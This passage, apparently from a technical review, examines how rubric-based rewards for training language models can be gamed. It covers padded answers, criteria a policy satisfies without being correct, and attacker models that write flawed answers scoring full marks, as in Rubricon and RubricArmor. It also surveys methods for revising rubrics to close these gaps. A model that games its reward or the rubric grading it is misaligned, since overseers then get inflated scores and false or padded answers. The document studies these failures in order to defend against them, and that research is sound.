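| Plus universal requirement | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 53.3 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
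| Plus pairs, control from before training | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 61.0 |
| Plus pairs, control from previous step | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 56.5 |

The rubric scores use human-written rubrics for prompts outside the training set. For the win rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the policy's answer with the original model's without a rubric. A win counts only if Gemini picks the same answer in both presentation orders, so the original model scores below 50% against itself.

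Human-written rubrics alone raised the rubric-free win rate in both domains, unlike the machine-written ones in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Gemini was told to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, which may explain part of the difference, although it was also told to ignore length.

Adding criteria from pairs raised the win rate by a further 5 to 9 points. But much of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer answers. The raw score rose from 46.4 to as much as 55.0, while the length-corrected score rose only from 28.0 to between 30.4 and 31.5. With the universal requirement alone, the length-corrected score was 30.3. None of these measures counts false statements. The closest is GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy after training on the science problems rose from 36.2% with the human-written rubrics to about 38% with criteria from pairs.

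### Criteria that stay and criteria that change

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Language models write the training criteria, so the results are less informative about how to extend an expert's rubric. But the system separates criteria it keeps throughout training from criteria it adds and later drops.

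Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results on each question and writes *persistent* criteria, which stay in use throughout training. For about 4,000 prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, the persistent criteria are the machine-written rubrics supplied with the dataset.

At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's reports on a question, along with the sources the policy found, and can write up to five *evolving* criteria. Positive criteria reward a strength or relevant fact that appears in some reports and that no existing criterion covers. Negative criteria penalize a fault in the reports. For example, a policy can raise its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a negative criterion can remove that advantage. The instructions limit negative criteria to mistakes a report makes, not strengths it lacks.

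To keep the list short, the system removes evolving criteria on which all the reports score the same. It then keeps a fixed number of the remaining criteria, those whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

This rule can discard criteria that protect against rare faults. If 8 of 16 answers to the painkiller question lack a heading, a criterion about headings has a standard deviation of 0.5. If one of the 16 contains an overdose, a criterion against it has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the heading criterion ranks higher. Once no answer contains an overdose, the system deletes the overdose criterion, and the fault can return unpenalized until GPT-4.1 detects it again. Persistent criteria don't have this problem, so they are better suited to safety requirements.

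Reading sources made the criteria more specific. The researchers had a model with web access count the criteria that state what a report should say about a topic, rather than only naming the topic. These made up 22% of the criteria written without a search, 56% of the persistent criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. A criterion that only names a topic can reward false statements about it.

### What happens without the evolving criteria

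Shao and colleagues removed the evolving criteria and trained with only the persistent ones. The average score on three benchmarks, including HealthBench, fell by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. The full reinforcement learning stage raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria probably account for a modest part of that gain.

The source of the fixed criteria also mattered. In short runs on scientific prompts, training with criteria written without a search raised the score on a scientific literature benchmark from 73.4 to 83.2 but lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8. Criteria based on a search gave nearly the same gain on the literature benchmark, with a HealthBench score of 37.9. Scoring with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics revealed a loss that the training criteria missed, and basing the fixed criteria on a search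 prevented that loss without any revision during training.

The model that writes the criteria doesn't need to be stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the criteria and served as judge, 1,000 training steps raised the average by 4.4 points. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini in those roles, the gain was 5.7 points.

### Which answers to compare

Comparing a policy's answers with each other can show only what separates them. Two other methods bring in better answers from outside.

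In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) revise machine-written rubrics before training, using answers from stronger models. They argue from theory that mistakes about the highest-scoring responses do the most damage. In their model, the quality of the trained policy is a weighted average over responses, with weights proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is a response's rubric score from 0 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that scores 1 counts about 150 times as much as one that scores 0.5, so a false dose does far more damage in an answer with full marks than in a mediocre one.

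GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the question alone, then repeatedly revises it by comparing the two answers that currently score highest. In one example, a girl has pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers correctly diagnose a blood clot behind the eye and both score 18 out of 20, but only one recommends urgent imaging. The revised rubric includes a criterion for imaging, among other changes, and the answers then score 25 and 22 out of 27.

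Revising the rubrics four times using strong answers from a varied set of models raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. Revising them once using a pair of answers from a weaker model lowered the score slightly, to 0.291. In longer runs, the repeatedly revised rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

But strong answers are less useful for finding faults. When Zhang and colleagues classified the revisions to their medical rubrics, 56.5% of the added penalties and 67.2% of the error corrections came from comparing the weaker model's answers.

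Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, test each proposed criterion against a reference answer. They subtract the average score of four candidate answers on that criterion from the reference's score:

$$\text{value of a criterion} = \text{score of the reference} - \text{average score of the candidates}$$

If the reference avoids the overdose, a criterion against the overdose has a value of 0.75 when three of the four candidates contain it and 1 when all four do. The criterion's value is therefore highest when every candidate shares the fault, whereas comparing the candidates with each other would not reveal the fault. However, a model must first propose the criterion, and it sees the reference only in its first pass over the examples.

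A memory stores the criteria and their values by topic, and the best criteria for each topic guide the rubrics for new questions. Once the memory stops improving, a policy trains on the resulting rubrics and writes new candidates that satisfy them. The comparison then starts again with these harder cases.

One such round exposed a gap in the criteria for a stroke patient. The new candidate described in detail how to remove the clot mechanically but didn't make clear why this was better than a clot-dissolving drug five hours after the first symptoms. The system added a criterion that rewards comparing the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

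On medical questions, a policy trained with Gunjal and colleagues' original machine-written rubrics beat its base model 49.6% of the time. The win rate rose to 56.0% with the memory and to 60.6% after the new candidates. On summaries of government reports, the new candidates made almost no difference (52.9% against 52.6%).

However, differing from the reference isn't always a fault. One of the criteria with the maximum value was for avoiding formatting and answering in a single paragraph. The reference answers happened to be written that way, but a patient might prefer a list. The judge that decided the win rates also used the reference as its standard, so a policy could raise its win rate by imitating such features.

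### Faults that both answers share

Comparing pairs works only if the two answers differ in the fault. Suppose it appears in a share $p$ of the current policy's answers and $r$ of the control's. One random pair differs with probability

$$d = p(1-r) + r(1-p)$$

and at least one of eight independent pairs differs with probability $1-(1-d)^8$.

| Share of current answers with the fault | Share of control answers with the fault | Chance that at least one pair differs |
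|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 55% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The original model is a better control for faults that training has made common, because the policy from one step earlier will have nearly the same faults as the current one. Yet the two controls did about equally well in Rezaei and colleagues' results. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from ordinary variation between answers rather than from detecting drift away from the original model.

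Finding the fault may also come too late. If all 16 answers that GRPO scores contain the overdose, a new criterion penalizing it lowers every score by the same amount, so the answers' advantages don't change. The policy can learn to avoid the fault only after it writes at least one answer without it.

The comparing model also has to be able to recognize a fault. Shan and Shao list feedback loops and dependence on the evaluator among the risks of letting criteria and policy change together. A loop could start if the comparing model mistakes detail for quality. It would reward the longer answer, the policy would add detail, and the comparing model would reward the added detail in the next comparison.

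### Criteria that no expert has read

New criteria can quickly come to account for a large share of a rubric's points. In one chemistry example, the task is to find an economical way to make a ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal. The chemist's rubric has positive criteria worth 51 points, plus penalties for specific errors such as an impossible structure. Comparisons with the original model add 13 criteria worth 43 points, so nearly half of the available points depend on criteria not written by a chemist.

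Some of the additions are sensible, such as a requirement not to switch languages halfway through. But seven, worth 21 points, reward more content, including purification, the economics of each step and plans for larger-scale production. Only one, worth 3 points, rewards being concise. Others repeat what the chemist had already covered, such as starting from glyoxal and naming chemicals correctly, so these now count twice.

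The added criteria that the paper shows for the other control are mostly about a gene that protects neurons, not this molecule. This may only be a mistake in the figure. If it happened in training, the policy lost points for not discussing neurons in a chemistry answer, and an expert reading the criteria would have noticed immediately.

Three passes over the 1,500 general prompts, at about eight new criteria per prompt each time, produce around 36,000 criteria. That is more than twice as many as people wrote for the original rubrics, and reading them all would be a large job. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model group the additions by theme. About 8% concerned practicality, 8% gaming the rubric and 5% evidence for claims. An expert could review a sample from each theme, or only the criteria with the largest weights, but a criterion within a reasonable-sounding theme can still contain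 a false medical claim.

### A reward that changes its meaning

Suppose the policy always writes Response B, which earns a reward of 1.0. After the system adds a dose criterion worth 5 points, the same answer earns 10 out of 15, or 0.67. The reward has fallen although the policy hasn't changed. Adding a criterion that every answer already meets raises the reward of an answer with less than full marks, again without any change in the policy.

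Revising the criteria during training doesn't disturb individual GRPO updates, because all the answers in a group are graded on the same criteria. But a trainer can no longer use the reward curve to compare checkpoints or to decide when to stop. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within one run. They suspect this is because the benchmarks use different criteria and judges from those used in training.

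Rezaei and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every checkpoint on the same human-written rubrics. This makes the scores comparable, but these rubrics have omissions too.

### Whether revision can stop a drift

The most direct evidence is a small experiment by Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of methods that let language models look up documents before answering. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the survey mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. In the run with evolving criteria, the system added penalties for irrelevant code, and answers with code became less common than in the run with the fixed rubric.

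So revising the rubric during training can suppress an unlisted fault that is already appearing. But this was one question with a deliberately thin rubric, and the fault was easy to spot, because a survey shouldn't contain a Python script. Some answers also had no code, so GRPO could reinforce those.

The larger experiments mostly test whether revising the criteria can prevent a policy from deteriorating. Rezaei and colleagues revise the criteria from the first step, and Zhang and colleagues finish revising before training. Xu and colleagues use answers from a policy that has learned to satisfy the current rubric, but they measure the benefit in a policy restarted from Qwen3-8B. None of these experiments tests whether revision can repair a policy that has already deteriorated under a fixed rubric.

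Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy would be a good test case. Comparing its answers with the original model's much shorter ones would immediately reveal the padding. The extra false claims would be harder to find, because the model making the comparison would have to pick them out from many true ones. Continuing the training with revised criteria and counting errors at each checkpoint would show whether the policy's answers became more accurate again or only shorter.

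## Testing a rubric for gaps before training

A trainer can look for gaps in a rubric before training by asking a language model to write a bad answer that would still get full marks. If such an answer can contain a threefold overdose of paracetamol, the rubric needs a criterion about doses, and the physician can add one before the policy learns from the omission. A trainer who revises criteria during training has to wait until the policy makes a mistake.

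Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, build this kind of test into a rubric-writing system developed at the company Handshake AI. All the rubrics in their experiments are machine-written. GPT-5.1 drafts five for each task, and the system keeps the draft whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds some criteria, removes others, and repeats both steps once.

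### Four sources of missing criteria

The system looks for additions in four places, one after another:

1. The rejected drafts. A model picks out criteria that check something the chosen draft doesn't.
2. The prompt. A model splits the user's request into separate requirements, marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered, and writes criteria for the gaps.
3. A deliberately weak answer. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A reviewer model lists its defects, and another call turns the defects that the rubric misses into criteria.
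4. A deliberately complete answer. A model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and a reviewer lists what a good answer would still need. Another call turns those omissions into criteria.

The first two steps would do little to improve the painkiller rubric. The search through the prompt covers only explicit requests, and few people ask a chatbot not to invent doses. The search through rejected drafts skips any criterion that every sample answer passes, so it would skip a ban on false doses if no sample answer gave a false dose.

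The weak answer is more promising. The instructions for writing it rule out obvious factual errors "unless the rubric would clearly miss them", and the painkiller rubric would clearly miss a wrong dose, so this step could produce Response B.

Whether that helps depends on how the new criterion is worded. The reviewer mostly reports missing information, so the criterion might be "states that the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is 4 grams". Response B fails this criterion, but so does Response A, which gives no dose. If the criterion has a weight of 5, B still leads by 10 points to 8. A criterion against recommending doses above 4 grams would put A ahead.

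An example in *Rubricon* shows the same tendency. A user in a Nigerian village asks whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, is available there. The weak and complete answers lead to five new criteria. Four require extra content, such as warning signs that call for urgent care, and the fifth requires extra content if the answer mentions lidocaine products sold in pharmacies. A search for faults can therefore add presence-based criteria, the kind that accompanied more false claims in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.

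The system has one safeguard against fabrication. A new criterion may demand a specific figure or citation only if that detail comes from the prompt or is common knowledge. Otherwise, a judge that only checks whether a figure is present would reward an invented one. The limit for paracetamol probably counts as common knowledge, but the limit for a rare drug doesn't, so the system would skip or loosen a criterion that demanded it.

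### Why the reviewer doesn't see the rubric

The reviewer receives only the question and the answer, and isn't told how the answer was produced. A weak answer should already meet every criterion, so a reviewer with the rubric could check off each criterion and report no problems. Without the rubric, it has to compare the answer with its own idea of a good one. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on the same separation when they compared rubric-based verdicts with rubric-free judgments. *Rubricon* reintroduces the rubric only in the next call, which discards defects that an existing criterion already covers.

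The reviewer's instructions still limit what it can find. They list missing facts, caveats, safety considerations and next steps, along with misleading framing and evasiveness. They don't list plainly false statements separately, although the reviewer might report a wrong dose as a figure the answer should have given precisely.

The instructions for reviewing the weak answer list style and "padding or unnecessary background definitions" among the things that don't count as defects. The same phrase appears in the instructions for reviewing the complete answer, where it makes sense because an answer doesn't need padding to be complete. In the review of the weak answer, however, it means the reviewer is supposed to ignore padding that is there. A rubric tested this way may gain criteria about missing warnings, while a padded 900-word answer can still get full marks.

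### Removing criteria that favor the weaker model

Some additions make a rubric worse, so the system then removes criteria. Its main signal is the *strong–weak edge*, the difference between how often a strong and a weak model satisfy a criterion:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers on } c \;-\; \text{pass rate of weak answers on } c$$

For each task, GPT-5.1 writes five strong answers and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes three weak ones. GPT-5 mini judges each answer three times on each criterion. A criterion's edge is the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do, and the system deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.1. Suppose a criterion rewards advising against ibuprofen, and all five strong answers and one weak answer do so. Its edge is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, so it stays. If another criterion rewards stating a maximum dose, and two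 strong answers and all three weak ones state one, its edge is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the system deletes it.

With so few answers, chance has a large effect. If one strong answer fails a criterion that the other seven answers pass, the edge is −0.2, which is enough to delete the criterion. When both models meet a criterion in 90% of their answers, a result like this occurs about 30% of the time, even with a perfect judge. Many absence-based criteria have similarly high pass rates, because most answers from either model avoid the fault.

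A second filter is even stricter about absence-based criteria. A language model flags any criterion that an evasive answer could pass. Its instructions give the example "Does not fabricate data", which an answer with no data would pass. The instructions make exceptions for necessary safety criteria and common misconceptions, but the exceptions don't always work. In one example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. The filter removed a criterion against advice that could increase the danger and another against inventing the friend's medical history.

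Tkachenko and colleagues note that all the sample answers passed three of the criteria removed in this example, and they think future answers are unlikely to fail them. This assumption is reasonable when a rubric only compares finished models. But during training, a policy can start to produce errors absent from the sample answers. *RubricCraft* (2026), which finds missing criteria by comparing several attempts at a task, warns that every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety constraint. It recommends checking such a criterion against the task before removing it.

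### How much each step improves agreement with experts

To evaluate the generated rubrics, the researchers collected answers to each task from eight models and ranked them separately by the generated rubric and by an expert-written one. They report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlation over four benchmarks (HealthBench, PRBench, and two others on professional and consumer tasks). Each row builds on the one before.

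| Stage | Agreement with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from rejected drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Requirements in the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Defects in weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Omissions in complete answers | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removal of misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Weak answers produce the largest gain, 0.026, which is more than half of the total improvement over the selected draft. The gain is larger on *PRBench*'s finance and law tasks, where agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.471, than on HealthBench, where it rose from 0.339 to 0.356. The researchers always ran the steps in this order, so the table doesn't show what the weak answers would contribute alone.

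A second round of additions and removals raised agreement to 0.428 with about 32 criteria. Some of this improvement may come from having more criteria. Merging all five drafts without any probing gave agreement of 0.402, but the merged rubrics had 103 criteria on average. Probing therefore gives slightly better agreement with less than a third of the criteria, which makes the rubrics easier to review and cheaper for a judge to apply.

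Agreement between the generated and expert rubrics is still low in absolute terms. At a correlation of 0.43, they put two answers in the same order roughly two times out of three, compared with one in two by chance.

### Training on the tested rubrics

The closest competitor in these tests was *Recursive Rubric Decomposition*, a method developed at Meta and described in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). It starts from eight ordinary answers to each prompt. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, a model splits that criterion into narrower ones. The method also drops near-duplicates and criteria that favor a weaker model, a filter that *Rubricon* adapts. On one benchmark, rubrics grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

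Splitting makes a vague criterion more exact, but none of the answers is written to defeat the rubric, so a fault that strong models seldom commit may never come up. Adding ordinary weak answers doesn't solve this. A judge chose the better of two responses 62.3% of the time using rubrics made with GPT-4o's sample answers alone, and 60.3% of the time when answers from a weaker model were added. The weak answers in *Rubricon* are more informative because they are supposed to pass the existing rubric, so any serious defect in them points to a gap.

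Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with their own rubrics and once with rubrics from Recursive Rubric Decomposition. They then scored both policies on 500 other prompts using the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with their rubrics scored 0.739 and the other 0.708, a difference of 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427). The judge that gave these scores had also supplied the training rewards, but the advantage was similar when GPT-5 mini (0.027) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.035) rescored the answers.

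The interval covers variation between prompts, not between training runs, and the paper reports only one run for each method. The paper also compares two whole systems, with no policy trained on the unprobed drafts, so we can't tell how much of the 0.0315 comes from the weak answers. It doesn't report how long the trained policy's answers are or how many false claims they contain.

### Attacks that must succeed before a repair

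Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, also use deliberately bad answers but check each one before changing the rubric. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect it has planted.
2. The judge grades the answer. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
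3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the defect is really there and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
5. The judge grades the same answer again. If the answer now fails a criterion, a reviewer checks that the change is justified and hasn't removed valid requirements.

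The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no accepted change.

In the paper's simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks, as Response B does. The repaired rubric also checks the location. For the painkiller question, an attacker could plant the overdose and describe it to the quality judge, who would only have to confirm the error, whereas the reviewer in *Rubricon* has to find it unaided.

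To measure rubric quality, Yang and colleagues counted how often a rubric gave the higher score to the better of two responses, averaged over nine sets of general, mathematical, coding and safety questions. They also removed parts of the attack:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
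| Attacker writes an answer without planting a defect | 72.8% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

The method in the second row amounts to asking a model to criticize its own rubric, which helps little. Asking it to write an ordinary good answer doesn't help much more, although that version also left out the quality judge. The best competing method, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of high-scoring answers, reached 74.0%. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria, and on one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

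For the training test, the researchers generated rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chatbot requests and trained three policies with GRPO. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks, including all those that corrected for length or style. They also tested the policies on HealthBench's hard conversations. The table compares RubricArmor with the best result from any of the four other kinds of rubric:

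| Policy | Average before training | Average, best other rubrics | Average, RubricArmor | Accuracy, best other rubrics | Accuracy, RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 37.2 | 37.9 | 33.9 | 35.0 |

RubricArmor had the highest average score across five qualities with every policy, but it led on accuracy, the quality most closely related to false statements, with only one policy. The differences are small, and the researchers report no repeated runs. They also raised negative scores to zero before averaging, which hides how far a harmful answer fell below zero. These results are good evidence that repaired rubrics produce better answers overall, but weak evidence that they reduce false claims.

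Seven rounds of attack are also few compared with a training run, where a policy that generates 16 responses per prompt over five passes produces 80 answers to each question.

### When the experts' own list is the standard

Agreement with an expert's rubric can't reveal what the expert left out, and a good addition can even lower that agreement. For example, the physician's painkiller rubric ranks Response B above Response A. If a probe finds the overdose and this leads to a new criterion that puts A first, the revised rubric agrees less with the physician's.

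Something similar may affect the peanut example. One added criterion penalized answers that stated with certainty that the friend was having anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. After this and other criteria were removed, agreement with the physicians' rubric rose from 0.42 to 0.93. Tkachenko and colleagues defend deleting it partly on the ground that none of the physicians' criteria concerned diagnostic certainty. They are probably right here, since a clear warning could save the friend's life. But the same argument would justify deleting any useful criterion the physicians hadn't thought of.

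The HealthBench training result has the same limitation, because the physicians' criteria were the standard there too.

Asking people to choose between answers is a better test here, because they can reject an answer for a fault that no rubric lists. On such a test, with 1,147 pairs, *Rubricon* matched human choices 59.8% of the time, against 59.3% for the next-best method and 58.7% for Recursive Rubric Decomposition. With a standard error of almost 2 points, the three are indistinguishable. RubricArmor's lead of 3.1 points over its best competitor also comes from choices between answers, but those answers were not medical.

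### One model in every role

GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts, the weak answers, the reviews and the new criteria in *Rubricon*, so its "separate" reviewer was another call to the same model. RubricArmor's agents also share one model, except the judge that applies the criteria. If that model treats a wrong dose as correct, the attacker won't plant it as an error, the reviewer won't flag it, and no new criterion will forbid it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

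*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much the choice of checking model matters. Its benchmark consists of questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest response has to say so. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence proved there was no effect. An attacker's answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

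Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. Depending on the model, attackers found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks. On a harder set of 45 tasks, the lowest rate was 36%. Attackers never exploited rubrics based on a hidden list of what an honest answer may claim on those 45 tasks. This is partly because the same list was used to determine which answers were dishonest, but the result also suggests that an author who knows the right answer can close many of these gaps.

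The researchers then kept 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the attacks on them and the scores fixed, and changed only the model that checked whether the attacks were dishonest. Claude Opus 5 found 15 successful attacks. GPT-5.6-sol found 34 and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30, including all 15 that Claude had found. Claude, which had written the rubrics, found the fewest, as we would expect if a model overlooks the same problems when checking answers as when writing rubrics. The other two may have flagged some acceptable answers, and Qin and colleagues don't claim to know which checker was right. But Gemini didn't reject any of the honest reference answers, so its higher count probably wasn't due to general strictness.

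Using models from different companies for the attack, the review and the repair would be an inexpensive precaution, though it wouldn't help with errors that all the models learned from similar sources.

### Probing an expert's draft

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review machine-written rubrics. They also suggest that their steps for adding and removing criteria could start from a rubric written by a person. They don't test this, but the steps would need few changes.

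For the painkiller rubric, a model would write the weakest answer that meets the physician's three criteria, and the judge would confirm that it gets full marks. A second physician, who hasn't seen the rubric, would then read the answer and mark anything wrong, harmful or unnecessary. Sadler's account of latent criteria, which experts often think of only when a piece of work violates them, is a reason to expect this to work. The first physician would add the missing criteria, and the judge would check that the weak answer now loses points and that several good answers, including short ones, don't.

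Removing criteria would need more caution. A negative strong–weak edge is a good reason for the physician to reread a criterion, but eight sample answers are too few to justify deleting it automatically. Criteria against false or dangerous statements should stay even if every sample answer passes them.

If reading one weak answer takes five minutes, covering all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take about 420 hours, or less than two hours for each of the 262 physicians who wrote the criteria. Writing new criteria would take additional time. Yang and colleagues suggest reusing confirmed defects across similar questions to save computation, which could also save physicians' time. For example, if one answer contains an invented dose, physicians would have reason to add a dose criterion to other questions about drugs.

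The test in *Rubricon* can't assess the benefit of probing a rubric, because it measures agreement with the expert's original draft, and any revision that changes the ranking of answers can only lower that agreement. A fairer test would train one policy on the draft and another on the version revised after probing, then have physicians who have seen neither rubric compare the two policies' answers and count the false claims.

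## Measuring how much of response quality a rubric covers

Probing a draft uncovers gaps one at a time, but a trainer who has closed five of them can't tell whether one remains or fifty. That takes a measure of *coverage*, the share of what matters for the quality of a response that the rubric's criteria check:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{importance of the qualities that some criterion checks}}{\text{importance of all the qualities that matter}}$$

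If correct doses make up 30% of what matters in an answer about painkillers, and the physician's three criteria check everything else, coverage is 70%. The trainer can work out what the rubric checks by reading it, but calculating coverage also requires a complete list of what matters. A physician who had that list would have used it to write the rubric, so researchers substitute something easier to obtain.

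### Nine types of defect

The most detailed attempt to measure rubrics directly comes from the data company Snorkel AI. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow methods that psychologists and education researchers use to check tests and questionnaires. They sort rubric defects into nine types and call the scheme RIFT, short for "Rubric Failure Taxonomy":

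| Type | Defect |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words like "clear" or "professional" have no concrete standard |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without a reference value or source |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements |
| Missing criteria | The prompt implies a requirement that no criterion checks |
| Rigid | A criterion demands something narrower than the prompt does |
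| Redundant | Two criteria score the same thing |
| Hackable | Length, headings or keywords can earn a top score |
| Misaligned | A criterion rewards the wrong goal or assumes something false |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can make up for failing the main requirement |

"Missing criteria" is narrower than a rubric omission because it covers only requirements that the prompt implies, and nothing in the painkiller question implies a criterion about invented doses. Response B is closer to the "hackable" type, which applies when a poor answer could easily get a top score, because it received full marks despite containing a threefold overdose.

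To learn which statistics reveal which defects, the researchers deliberately damaged 60 human-written rubrics. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each of the first eight defect types, they altered half the criteria in every rubric, which gave 480 damaged versions. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made one version with a quarter of the criteria altered and one with three-quarters altered for each type, which gave another 240. They then compared 17 statistics before and after the damage. The ninth type changes only the weights, so they tested it separately.

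### Deleting criteria leaves content validity intact

*Content validity* is the extent to which the items in a test are relevant to its subject and represent it fully. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple statistic for the relevance part in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and if $n_i$ of them say yes, the *content validity ratio* of criterion $i$ is

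$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every expert considers the criterion essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. With five experts, four votes give 0.6 and two votes give −0.2. A rubric's score is the average of its criteria's ratios.

The panel in this study was GPT-5.5, which invented five experts for each task, such as a medical director and a documentation auditor, and voted in each role. The ratios therefore measure one language model's judgments in five roles. A separate panel of three other models confirmed the largest effects, but no human experts voted.

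The table shows the effects of altering half the criteria, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A dash means no statistically clear change. The last column is for a score explained in the next example.

| Seeded defect | Change in number of criteria | Effect on average CVR | Effect on representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | 0 | −2.83 | −0.38 |
| Rigid | 0 | −2.04 | −0.38 |
| Misaligned | 0 | −1.85 | – |
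| Redundant | +7.3 | – | – |
| Non-atomic | −3.9 | – | – |
| Missing criteria | −7.3 | – | −0.38 |

Rewriting criteria so that keywords or length could satisfy them made the average CVR collapse, but deleting half the criteria left it intact, because the panel votes only on the criteria in the rubric. Suppose the three painkiller criteria have ratios of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, for an average of 0.6. Deleting the first, second or third leaves an average of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A random deletion therefore leaves the expected average at 0.6, and deleting the weakest criterion raises it. A rubric with no criterion about doses could still score a perfect 1.

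Other averages have the same weakness. Merging pairs of criteria into compound ones raised the rubrics' average relevance by 1.5 standard deviations, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. Rewarding a rubric-writing model for average relevance would teach it to write fewer and vaguer criteria.

### Identifying a defect without the original rubric

The 17 statistics are more informative together than any one of them is alone. A simple classifier used them to name the seeded defect correctly in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight types. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric and named the defect directly, was right in 56.7% of cases. It often reported problems that weren't there, and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

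The comparison favors the classifier because it received the *change* in each statistic from the original rubric to the damaged one, while Claude saw only one version. A drop of seven criteria clearly suggests deletion, but detecting the drop requires knowing the original number. A trainer with a newly written rubric has no fuller version to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that norms from many rubrics would have to replace the original. Norms would help less with omissions than with other defects, since a short rubric may belong to an easy question.

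An alternative is to ask a model whether the rubric is missing anything. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) did this with an earlier version of RIFT on HealthBench Professional, whose 525 conversations have only about two physician-written criteria each. GPT-5.4 flagged a missing criterion in 97.7% of the conversations, and a majority of five judges did so in 89.1%.

With two criteria per conversation, those rates are believable. But a warning that applies to nearly every rubric can't show which ones have the largest gaps. The five judges also disagreed about where the defects were, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of defect. The same models agreed far better when they graded responses, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. Dixit and Hosseini had no human labels, so it's unknown which judge was most accurate.

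### Weights that run against importance

A rubric can include a criterion but give it almost no weight. To test for this, Aich and colleagues checked whether each rubric gave more weight to the criteria with higher CVRs. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same CVR, so the criteria could not be ranked. In 10 of the other 48, weight and CVR were negatively correlated, meaning the human author tended to give more points to criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential.

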